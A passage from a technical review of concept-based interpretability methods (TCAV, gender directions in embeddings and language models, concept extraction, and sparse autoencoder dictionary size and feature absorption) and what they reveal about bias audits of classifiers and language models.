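Photographs of men also show what the men are wearing and where they are. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, object that a concept such as "man" is therefore a "bag of concepts", which might include a white shirt, an office and an ethnicity. In an earlier example from Kim and colleagues, the three pictures of stripes ranked most similar to a "CEO" concept were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties that CEOs wear.

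Tong and Kagal trained five classifiers to tell doctors from nurses, with different proportions of men and women in each job, and built "man" and "woman" concepts from 100 pictures each. For the model with balanced training data, the two concepts' TCAV scores differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When men made up three quarters of the doctors and women three quarters of the nurses, the scores differed by 37.5 points, although the model's accuracy differed between the groups by only 3.7 points. When all the doctors were women and all the nurses men, the gap in scores was slightly smaller, at 34.5 points, but the gap in accuracy grew to 25.9 points. The TCAV scores showed that the models had learned something related to gender, but not how much it affected their accuracy.

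The gender pictures also showed mostly white people. This imbalance raised the gender concepts' scores for volleyball in a classifier for basketball and volleyball players, and Tong and Kagal concluded that the scores reflected both gender and race. An auditor could balance the pictures by ethnicity, or split "man" into narrower concepts, but only after realising that ethnicity might matter.

### Explicit and implicit abuse

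Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to know whether abuse detectors from before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian racism that spread with it. They built their classifiers on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained them on different datasets. Two of the datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and one of general tweets, predate the pandemic. The other two, COVID-HATE and East Asian Prejudice, contain tweets about Asian people during the pandemic.

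The researchers called a post explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. They called every other abusive post implicit, including those whose writers insist on calling the disease "wuhanvirus". By this rule, 85% of the hateful posts in COVID-HATE were explicit, compared with 8% of those in the part of East Asian Prejudice that they checked.

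They defined each concept with 100 posts. "Generic hate" consisted of hateful tweets from before the pandemic, none of them directed at Asian people. One concept covered explicit anti-Asian abuse and two covered the implicit kind, one from each pandemic dataset. For comparison, they added random tweets and harmless tweets about the pandemic.

At first they computed CAVs with a linear classifier, as Kim and colleagues had, but they could not reproduce the results because these depended so heavily on the random posts. They switched to computing each CAV by averaging the activations of five posts drawn from the 100. They computed 1,000 CAVs per concept this way and calculated each one's TCAV score on 2,000 random tweets. The first four columns of numbers below are average TCAV scores, and the last two are AUROCs on the pandemic datasets.

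| Training data | Generic hate | Explicit anti-Asian | Implicit (COVID-HATE) | Implicit (East Asian Prejudice) | AUROC, mostly explicit test | AUROC, mostly implicit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| General tweets | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.21 | – | – | 0.35 | – | 0.86 |
| East Asian Prejudice | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

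The Wikipedia classifier fits the researchers' explanation, since it was sensitive to explicit but not implicit abuse and did better on the mostly explicit test. But the difference in AUROC is much smaller than the difference in TCAV scores. If explicitness were the only difference between the two tests, the results would imply an AUROC of about 0.76 for explicit posts and 0.63 for implicit ones. The classifier would then still rank implicit abuse somewhat better than chance, despite the TCAV score of 0.00.

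A score of 0.00 also means something different here than in Kim and colleagues' version. Random tweets scored 0.00 too, not 0.5, probably because the researchers averaged the activations without subtracting a baseline, so every CAV includes whatever all tweets have in common. The score therefore means that the classifier treats implicit abuse as no more abusive than ordinary tweets, not that it treats implicit abuse as evidence of harmlessness.

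The scores varied widely around these averages. For generic hate, the Wikipedia classifier's 1,000 scores had a standard deviation of 0.41. The maximum for scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 is 0.43, so most of the scores must have been close to 0 or 1. Roughly three quarters of the sets of five hateful tweets raised the abuse score for nearly every input, and the rest for almost none. Scores for the implicit posts from COVID-HATE were also mostly near 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.44 out of a possible 0.47. Both concepts apparently contain posts that the classifier treats very differently, and narrower concepts might separate them.

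### What changed besides breadth

The examples of "generic hate" contain no anti-Asian posts, although the name suggests a broad concept that covers the others. Comparing it with anti-Asian abuse therefore changes the target and topic as well as the breadth. This is probably why the classifier trained on East Asian Prejudice scored 0.00 for generic hate. An auditor who tested only that concept would conclude that the classifier does not respond to hate, although it detects anti-Asian hate with an AUROC of 0.94.

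The comparison between explicit and implicit posts is better controlled. Both kinds concern Asian people during the pandemic, and 86 of the 100 explicit posts came from COVID-HATE, the source of one of the implicit sets. The Wikipedia classifier's drop from 0.96 to 0.32 is therefore unlikely to be due mainly to topic or source. But "explicit" and "implicit" are both narrow concepts, so the comparison shows what merging them could hide without giving the merged concept's score.

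TCAV also fails to explain one of the test results. The researchers judged the COVID-HATE classifier insensitive to implicit abuse, with a score of 0.35, but it ranked the mostly implicit posts far better than the Wikipedia classifier did (0.86 against 0.64). The reason may be shared vocabulary, since the hateful posts in the two pandemic datasets had 50 of their 100 most frequent words in common, and about a third of those shared words concerned the pandemic.

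*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a way to change only how a post expresses hate. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit ones with the same target and intent, and the researchers kept the 375 rewrites that passed a manual check. They used these rewrites to test detectors trained only on explicit hate.

Implicit abuse is itself a broad category. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six types by how the writer disguises the message, and using these types improved detection in Chinese and English. However, *HatePrototypes* (2025) reports that reference vectors for explicit hate can be transferred to implicit hate, and vice versa, so the two may have more in common inside a model than the TCAV scores suggest.

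### How the mix of examples changes the result

Suppose an auditor defines a single concept, "anti-Asian abuse", and takes the examples from whichever dataset is at hand. In Nejadgholi and colleagues' version of TCAV, a CAV is the average of five posts' activations, r₁ to r₅. Its derivative is therefore the average of the five posts' own derivatives:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · (r₁ + … + r₅)/5 = [∇h(f(x)) · r₁ + … + ∇h(f(x)) · r₅]/5.

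This is the weighted mean that applies to merged effects in general, with the shares of explicit and implicit posts as the weights. Take invented derivatives of +1.0 for every explicit post and −0.2 for every implicit one, and assume they are the same for all inputs. With the explicit shares of the two pandemic datasets, the average derivatives are:

- 85% explicit: 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × (−0.2) = +0.82
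- 8% explicit: 0.08 × 1.0 + 0.92 × (−0.2) = −0.104

Using the same classifier and the same concept name, the first auditor would find that "anti-Asian abuse" raises the abuse score, and the second would find that it slightly lowers it. With these numbers, the sign of the effect changes when about 17% of the posts are explicit.

The TCAV score counts signs, so it does not follow the same formula. A CAV with one explicit and four implicit posts has a derivative of (1.0 − 0.8)/5 = +0.04, which is positive, so its TCAV score is 1. If 8 of the auditor's 100 posts are explicit, about 35% of random sets of five contain at least one of them, and the average TCAV score is 0.35. A weighted mean of the scores for explicit posts (1) and implicit posts (0) would be only 0.08. If the auditor averaged all 100 posts into a single CAV, its derivative would be −0.104 and the score would be 0. The number of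 posts per CAV can therefore change the score even if the model, concept and posts stay the same.

Nejadgholi and colleagues did not test a merged concept of explicit and implicit abuse. Their closest experiment measured a post's "degree of explicitness". They computed each CAV from the post and two explicit posts, then averaged the TCAV scores. The average should stay near 1 if the post is explicit and fall if it is implicit. The scores differed between the two kinds of posts, whereas the classifier's confidence did not distinguish them. The invented derivatives would not produce such a drop, since two explicit posts and one implicit post average +0.6. Some real combinations must contain weaker explicit posts or more strongly negative implicit ones.

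The researchers also used this measure to improve the classifier. They added the 3,000 posts with the lowest degree of explicitness in the East Asian Prejudice dataset to the Wikipedia training data, and the AUROC on the mostly implicit test rose from 0.64 to 0.81. Adding all 16,000 of the dataset's training posts raised it only to 0.72.

### One negative emotion or four

Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, compared a broad concept with narrower ones more directly. They tested whether three abuse classifiers relied too much on negative emotion, which is common in abuse but also occurs when people describe being mistreated. The broad concept consisted of sentences describing protected groups with words of disgust or anger. The narrower concepts were disgust, anger, sadness and fear.

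Besides the usual TCAV score, they calculated a magnitude by adding up the positive derivatives and dividing by the number of inputs. The magnitude distinguishes weak from strong influence, but it ignores negative derivatives, so it does not follow the weighted-mean formula either. The classifier trained on the TweetEval dataset had a TCAV score of 1 for the broad concept and for all four narrow emotion concepts. Its magnitude was 0.15 for the broad concept and 0.11 to 0.20 for the narrow ones. A classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset had similar TCAV scores, but its magnitude was only 0.04 for the broad concept and 0.03 to 0.08 for the narrow ones. The main finding was therefore unchanged: both classifiers associated negative emotion with abuse, but only the TweetEval classifier relied on it too heavily.

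The narrower concepts still showed a difference between emotions that the broad test missed. The researchers also tested the classifiers on abusive and harmless sentences that contained the same emotions, and measured their error (lower is better). A third classifier, trained on Civil Comments, did almost as badly as the TweetEval one on anger (0.35 against 0.36) but much better on disgust (0.13 against 0.36). The broad test gave only 0.41 and 0.50. The tests again differed in more than breadth, because the narrower ones replaced the protected groups with groups such as doctors and neighbours.

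### Unstable and entangled directions

An auditor has to know how much TCAV scores vary between runs before attributing a difference between two concepts' scores to the concepts' breadth. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as N grows, because some inputs have a derivative so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign. An auditor might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

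Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the TCAV score over many runs. To get a stable direction, they recommend computing the CAV as a difference of averages instead of training a classifier. *ConEx* (2026) also uses a difference of averages, but it subtracts the average for examples of other concepts instead of random examples. The difference-of-averages method doesn't specify which examples to subtract. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show that CAVs can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice, and that an attacker can exploit it.

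The choice of layer can also affect the result. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on ImageNet and on Elements, a synthetic dataset of shapes with different colours and textures. For one class in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, although the CAVs recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. In 23% of the combinations of concept and class on Elements, and 14% on ImageNet, the direction of the influence in at least a quarter of the layers was the opposite of that in the others. The abuse study used only one layer, so it could not have detected such a difference.

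Nicolson and colleagues also found that CAVs for related concepts become entangled, so a direction labelled with one concept also represents another. They trained a network on data in which every red shape was a triangle. "Red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class definition does not mention colour. When colours and shapes were mixed evenly, the score was not high. The researchers consider the high score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This does not quite rule out that the network used red as additional evidence, since every red shape in the training data was a triangle.

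When concepts are entangled, the CAV for a narrow concept may not distinguish it from related ones. In a skin cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", comparing each with images that had no vascular structures. The two CAVs should be opposites, but "regular" was more similar to "irregular" than to any other concept. This is probably partly because they shared the same kind of comparison images, so both CAVs partly represent the presence of any vascular structures. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs avoid this by training the linear classifier to separate one concept directly from the other.

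*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) proposes to reduce disagreement between layers by aligning the CAVs from all layers, merging them into one and translating the result back to each layer. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the TCAV scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the method trains the merged CAV to reduce this variation, so the lower figure doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. If different layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, merging their CAVs discards information about the model.

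*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce entanglement by computing many CAVs together and adding a penalty when they are not at right angles. In photographs of celebrities, for example, "beard" and "necktie" have similar CAVs because both are common in pictures of men. The penalty made the CAVs almost perpendicular while largely preserving how well they detected their concepts. If the penalty were too strong, the CAVs would no longer represent those concepts.

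This method has a further problem when a vocabulary contains both broad and narrow concepts, because a broad concept ought to overlap with its narrower parts. If the vectors for "explicit abuse" and "implicit abuse" are perpendicular and equally long, their average, "abuse", has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Forcing all three apart would turn "abuse" away from the two concepts it is supposed to cover. Erogullari and colleagues let users weaken the penalty for chosen pairs, so an auditor could weaken it between each broad concept and its narrower parts.

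## Gender treated as one concept or as many

A CAV represents a concept such as "woman" by a single direction. A year before TCAV, researchers had applied the same idea to gender in word embeddings, which give every word a fixed list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They removed the gender direction they found, but other researchers could still recover much of the gender bias from what was left. A more recent study of image classifiers found no single concept that matched gender well, although the classifier had learned from data in which gender predicted the answer.

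### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles that represents each word as 300 numbers. In such embeddings, the difference between two words' numbers often reflects how the words are related. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

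The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then computed the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences. This direction accounted for most of the variation, so they used it as the gender direction, g. They measured a neutral word's direct bias as the absolute cosine between its vector and g. Direct bias averaged 0.08 across 327 occupations.

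To remove the bias from a neutral word w, they subtracted its component along g and rescaled the result to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

Words like "queen" kept their gender component. A further step placed the two words of each chosen pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", at equal distances from every neutral word. Crowd workers rated 19% of the top 150 analogies that the embedding generated for "she" and "he" as stereotyped before the procedure, and 6% afterwards. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of quality.

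Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that gender could occupy more than one dimension, and they described an indirect bias between neutral words. For instance, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Such associations became less prominent after they removed the gender direction, but they had no ground truth for measuring how much indirect bias remained.

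*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested in two ways whether gender bias remained in a debiased word embedding. The first test took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words like "mother", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The second trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the gender association of the other 4,000. Gonen and Goldberg repeated both tests on another group's embedding, which had been trained to confine gender to one coordinate so that users could drop it.

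| Embedding | Test | Accuracy without debiasing | Accuracy after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction removed after training | Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Direction removed after training | Classification | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Gender confined to one coordinate | Clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| Gender confined to one coordinate | Classification | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give 50%. An auditor who measured direct bias in the first embedding would have found none, because the procedure sets every neutral word's component along g to zero.

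### Why the bias remains recoverable

The similarity of two words of length 1 is the sum of a part along the gender direction and a part perpendicular to it:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥.

Debiasing removes the part of two words' similarity that comes from the gender direction, which is usually tiny. This part is the product of the words' gender components, so for two occupations with the average component of 0.08, it is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If their similarity was 0.4, it is 0.396 after removal and rescaling. Two strongly gendered words with components of 0.3 would fall from 0.4 to 0.34 and still be close. This is why "nurse" keeps neighbours like "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" even though it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

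Those neighbours reveal gender because gender associations are correlated with other properties of words. Suppose "nurse" has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction g and 0.5 along a perpendicular direction for care work, while "engineer" has −0.3 and −0.5. Debiasing sets the first number to zero for both words, but they still differ in the second. An audit that measures only the component along g would therefore find no difference between them.

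The clusters may reflect topics rather than gender. Gonen and Goldberg's examples of strongly male words include "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery", and their female examples include "bra" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm could separate sport from clothing and motherhood without any information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg nevertheless see these clusters as a likely source of discrimination. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour some stereotypically male words and extend that preference to other such words, without being given an applicant's gender.

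The second audit therefore uses a broader concept of gender bias than the first, counting a word's closeness to other stereotyped words as well as to words like "he" and "she". But the test also changed. The first audit measures one number per word, while the second lets an algorithm use all 300 numbers, so the broader concept alone does not explain the different conclusions.

The results also do not show how many gender directions there are. *Null It Out* (2020) proposes repeatedly training a classifier and removing its direction, because several directions can each capture part of the same attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 such removals with a single removal based on group averages, and reports that the single removal hides gender from linear classifiers about as well. Part of the apparent need for many directions therefore came from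 choosing each one poorly.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tests LEACE, a method designed to stop any linear classifier from detecting a concept, on GloVe word embeddings. LEACE removed only 2 of 300 dimensions, and a nonlinear classifier could still identify gender with 96.3% accuracy. Whether a few directions "contain" gender therefore depends on which kind of classifier the auditor is worried about.

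### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to extract concepts from an image classifier, rather than defining a gender direction themselves, and then looked for concepts that might cause the classifier's mistakes. Their method requires images labelled with the correct class, but no labels for gender or any other suspected bias.

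For each class, they cut the images that the classifier had assigned to it into patches and recorded the activations for each patch. These form a matrix A with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates it as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where all entries of U and W must be zero or positive. Each column of W is a concept, a direction in the activations, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a patch contains. Since nothing can be negative, concepts can only add up and never cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts such as "sea" or "feathers". The auditor has to choose the number of concepts beforehand, as with the dictionary size of an SAE.

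The ranking relies on misclassified images. Take a classifier that has learned to associate waterbirds with water, and show it a waterbird in a forest. The bird itself is in the picture, so if the classifier calls it a landbird, the missing evidence is probably the water. If it calls a landbird at sea a waterbird, the water is probably the misleading evidence. Vitry and colleagues compute how the activations a would have to change to reduce the error L and take one step in that direction:

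a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the size of the step.

They then compare which concepts are active before and after. A concept's bias score is

S = ½(E_FN + E_FP).

E_FN is calculated on images of the class that the classifier missed. It is the share of those images in which the step switches the concept on, minus the share in which the step switches it off. E_FP is calculated on images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the class, with the subtraction reversed. The researchers flagged concepts with a score above 0.55.

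### Backgrounds and faces

Their first main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The researchers varied the number of concepts and the patch size, and looked for a concept whose most typical patches showed mainly background. They got the best results with ten or more concepts and patches about 50 pixels wide. With fewer concepts, a dedicated background concept was less likely to emerge.

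In this direct test of the number of concepts, a vocabulary that was too small could hide the finding. But in a simpler test with coloured digits, adding concepts beyond about nine brought little improvement, and the researchers suspect that with more concepts the algorithm spreads the colour over several of them.

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier had to decide whether a person was blond, and the researchers selected training images so that gender predicted the answer 95% of the time. They flagged an average of 3.2 concepts per classifier. Across the repeated runs, these included hair, lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, hairlines and dark backgrounds.

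The list had no concept called "gender", and none of its concepts matched gender closely. Ignoring sign, no concept's correlation with gender exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Among the statistically significant correlations, flagged concepts averaged 0.16 and other pairs of concept and attribute averaged 0.12. The corresponding averages for the background in Waterbirds were 0.39 and 0.15. The dark background was one of the better matches for gender, at 0.32.

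To test whether the flagged concepts mattered, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from the activations and reran the classifier. They measured worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and background, or class and gender. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Unchanged classifier | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
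|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The improvement was 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The CelebA result is uncertain because targeted and random removal differ by only 8.4 points, and the figure for random removal has a standard error of 17.9 points. Much of the bias also remained. Methods that retrain the classifier using gender labels reach 81% to 89% on CelebA.

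Vitry and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because patches of a single size cannot capture something spread over a whole face, or because the dataset's imbalance, about 6.5 non-blond people for every blond one, distorted the concepts. They did not test either explanation, and they reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA without varying the number of concepts or the patch size. So the experiment does not show that a different vocabulary would have found a gender concept.

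Another possibility is that the classifier barely represents gender as a single concept. The flagged hair concept seems to reflect length and shape, and a classifier could rely on long hair and make-up without combining them into anything like "woman". In that case, the low correlations would describe the classifier accurately and would not be a failure of the method.

The coloured digits show that removing a concept that matches the label well doesn't always help. The flagged concepts matched the colour at least as well as those in Waterbirds matched the background, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used for the audit. The researchers suspect that colour and shape were entangled, so that removing one damaged the other. The method also flagged one or two concepts on average in classifiers trained on digits whose colours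 were random. Those concepts had almost no correlation with colour, so an auditor who relied on the 0.55 threshold alone would have reported a bias that did not exist.

Expecting a single gender concept can mislead an auditor in two ways. With the word embeddings, the auditor finds and removes the concept, then wrongly concludes that the bias is gone. With CelebA, the auditor finds no such concept and may wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't depend on anything related to gender. Comparing accuracy across groups would reveal the second mistake without any concept vocabulary, but it requires the gender labels that Vitry and colleagues wanted to avoid.

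### Gender in language models

Language models compute a new vector for a word in every context, so results for fixed embeddings may not hold for these models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) still applies the 2016 method to current models, using pairs such as "He is" and "She is".

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) checked how much such a direction captures in four models. The first principal component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation among nine pairs of gendered words. An even split over nine directions would give 11%, but more than half of the variation was still unexplained. They then trained classifiers to predict whether a first name was more common among women or men. For Llama 3.1, accuracy was 75.2% using only the name's component along this direction and 75.5% using the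 full vector. For Mistral, using only that component lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 67.8%. One direction therefore summarized gender in first names well for most of the models, although An and colleagues found it hard to use for detecting biased decisions reliably.

First names are only one signal of gender. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines messages that combine a writing style associated with women or men with a name at the end. Probes identified the style with more than 97% accuracy whichever gender the name suggested, but they identified the name's gender with at most 72% accuracy. The paper concludes that the model represents the style and the name's gender in largely perpendicular parts of the same layer. The evidence is indirect, but if the conclusion is right, an auditor who derived a gender direction from names could miss a bias against a feminine writing style.

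Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT and found gender distributed over many of the numbers in its vectors. This does not show that the model has several gender directions, because a single direction can have a component in every one of those numbers. Their main result is that in sentences like "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), the vector for "plumber" often stayed on the male side of the gender direction despite the pronoun. Klein and colleagues rightly limit this conclusion to the direction they probed, because the model could have recorded the plumber's gender elsewhere.

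The method used to compute a gender direction can affect an audit's conclusion as much as the number of directions does. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared two methods on short biographies processed by BERT. An ordinary probe and LEACE each gave a single direction from which a classifier could predict gender as well as from the full vector. After the researchers removed LEACE's direction, a linear classifier could barely predict gender, but after they removed the probe's direction, it still predicted gender well. An auditor using LEACE would conclude that gender occupies a single direction, while an auditor using the probe would conclude that it doesn't, even with the same model and the same two labels.

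A vocabulary can also divide gender by meaning. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender, which links "the sister" to "she", from stereotypes, which link "the nurse" to "she". They switched off the 50 neurons in Llama 3.1 that contributed most to a set of stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, but the average probability of the correct answer to factual questions also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. An audit that measured only stereotypes would have counted this as a success. Measuring factual gender separately revealed the damage, even though the model itself did not keep the two kinds of gender apart.

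A single direction can nevertheless reveal a bias that other tests miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to judge whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. When they changed the stated gender in the applications, Llama 3.1's average predictions differed by less than 1 percentage point. When they left gender unstated and steered the model along one gender direction, the difference was 5 points, with men rated the worse risks. Adding strong implicit cues to gender moved the results of the stated-gender test towards those of the steering test.

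The gender direction was computed from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes, so it probably represents stereotyped traits as well as gender. That may be why testing with the direction revealed a dependence that changing a word in the application did not. It also means the audit cannot show whether the model rates men as worse risks, or rates anyone it associates with stereotypically masculine traits that way.

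## Small and large dictionaries for the same language model

In Vitry and colleagues' study of image classifiers, using too few concepts hid a background bias, and using too many seemed to split a colour across several concepts. Researchers have examined the same trade-off more closely in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because they can train dictionaries of different sizes on the same model activations. Larger dictionaries reproduce the activations more accurately. They also tend to replace broad latents with narrow ones, and the broad latents that remain can fail to activate on some inputs that fit their labels.

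### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. All eight learned from 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same sparsity penalty. The size of the dictionary was the only deliberate difference. Four of the eight are enough to show the trend:

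| Dictionary size | Latents active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about nine more are active on a typical token. The average latent is therefore active on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest dictionary and 0.04% in the largest. Latents are narrower in the larger dictionary, although nobody chose their breadth.

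The extra latents could describe things the small dictionary had missed, or they could divide up what it already covered. Earlier work had found both. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded characters, an effect called feature splitting. In a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller dictionary had not represented.

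To tell the two apart, Leask and colleagues use a method they call stitching, in which they insert a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now included twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent. Since they couldn't test every combination, as a shortcut they classified a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

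By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of the novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no similar latent. Chance differences between training runs probably explain few of these cases, because 94% of latents had a close counterpart when the researchers compared two dictionaries of the same size.

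When the researchers replaced latents in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts among the reconstruction latents, the description mostly became sparser, meaning that fewer latents were active on average. Some reconstruction latents resembled a single latent in the smaller dictionary, as expected from feature splitting. Others resembled several, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined concepts as well as divided them.

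### Why sparsity favours combined concepts

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one per combination, and activate only "blue square".

Both descriptions can be perfectly accurate, but the sparsity penalty favours the second. Let each colour and shape contribute a direction of length 1, all at right angles. A blue square then lies at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from the origin. If every latent's direction also has length 1, as researchers usually require, the penalties are:

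- six latents: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ
- nine latents: λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does. A combined latent lets the dictionary describe a coloured shape with one active latent instead of two, but only a larger dictionary has room for all the combinations. The network itself may still represent colour and shape independently.

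This kind of composition can split a single effect across several latents, just as dividing "mother" into six narrow features did. If the network lowers its score for anything blue, an auditor using the nine-latent vocabulary has no "blue" latent to attribute the effect to, only three latents that each apply to some blue shapes.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. They trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of those latents instead of on the network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and represented each latent as a sum of about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The entries for the rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words that start with R.

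To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of what distinguishes the latents was missing from their parts. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE decomposes the dictionary's weights without testing what the parts do in the network. "Einstein" may therefore be a combination of concepts in the dictionary but still a single unit in GPT-2.

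A large dictionary can split a concept into several latents even when the network makes no such distinction. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data drawn from two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two latents. An auditor who finds forty kinds of "hostility" in a large dictionary therefore can't conclude that the model distinguishes forty kinds.

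### How a broad latent develops gaps

Colours and shapes don't imply each other. The result is different when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Here "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. An SAE with a latent for each would have to activate both on the word "short". It can activate only one if the "short" latent also encodes the information about the first letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

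Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. The network's activations are p when only the parent is present and p + c when both are. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The parent's latent has the direction p. Its activation is 1 if the parent occurs alone and 1 − δ if the child is also present.
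- The child's latent has the direction c + δp. Its activation is 1 if the child is present and 0 otherwise.

When both are present, the SAE reconstructs (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c. The result is exact for every δ. If q is the probability that both are present and r the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average penalty is

λ[q(2 − δ) + r].

It falls from λ(2q + r) without absorption to λ(q + r) with full absorption. The number of active latents falls by the same proportion. In the researchers' toy model, the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%:

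| Input | Share of inputs | Active without absorption | Active with full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | parent, child | child |
| Neither | 75% | none | none |
| Average number active | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on such data, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them correctly. Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent's latent was active alongside the child's at 0.67 instead of 1.

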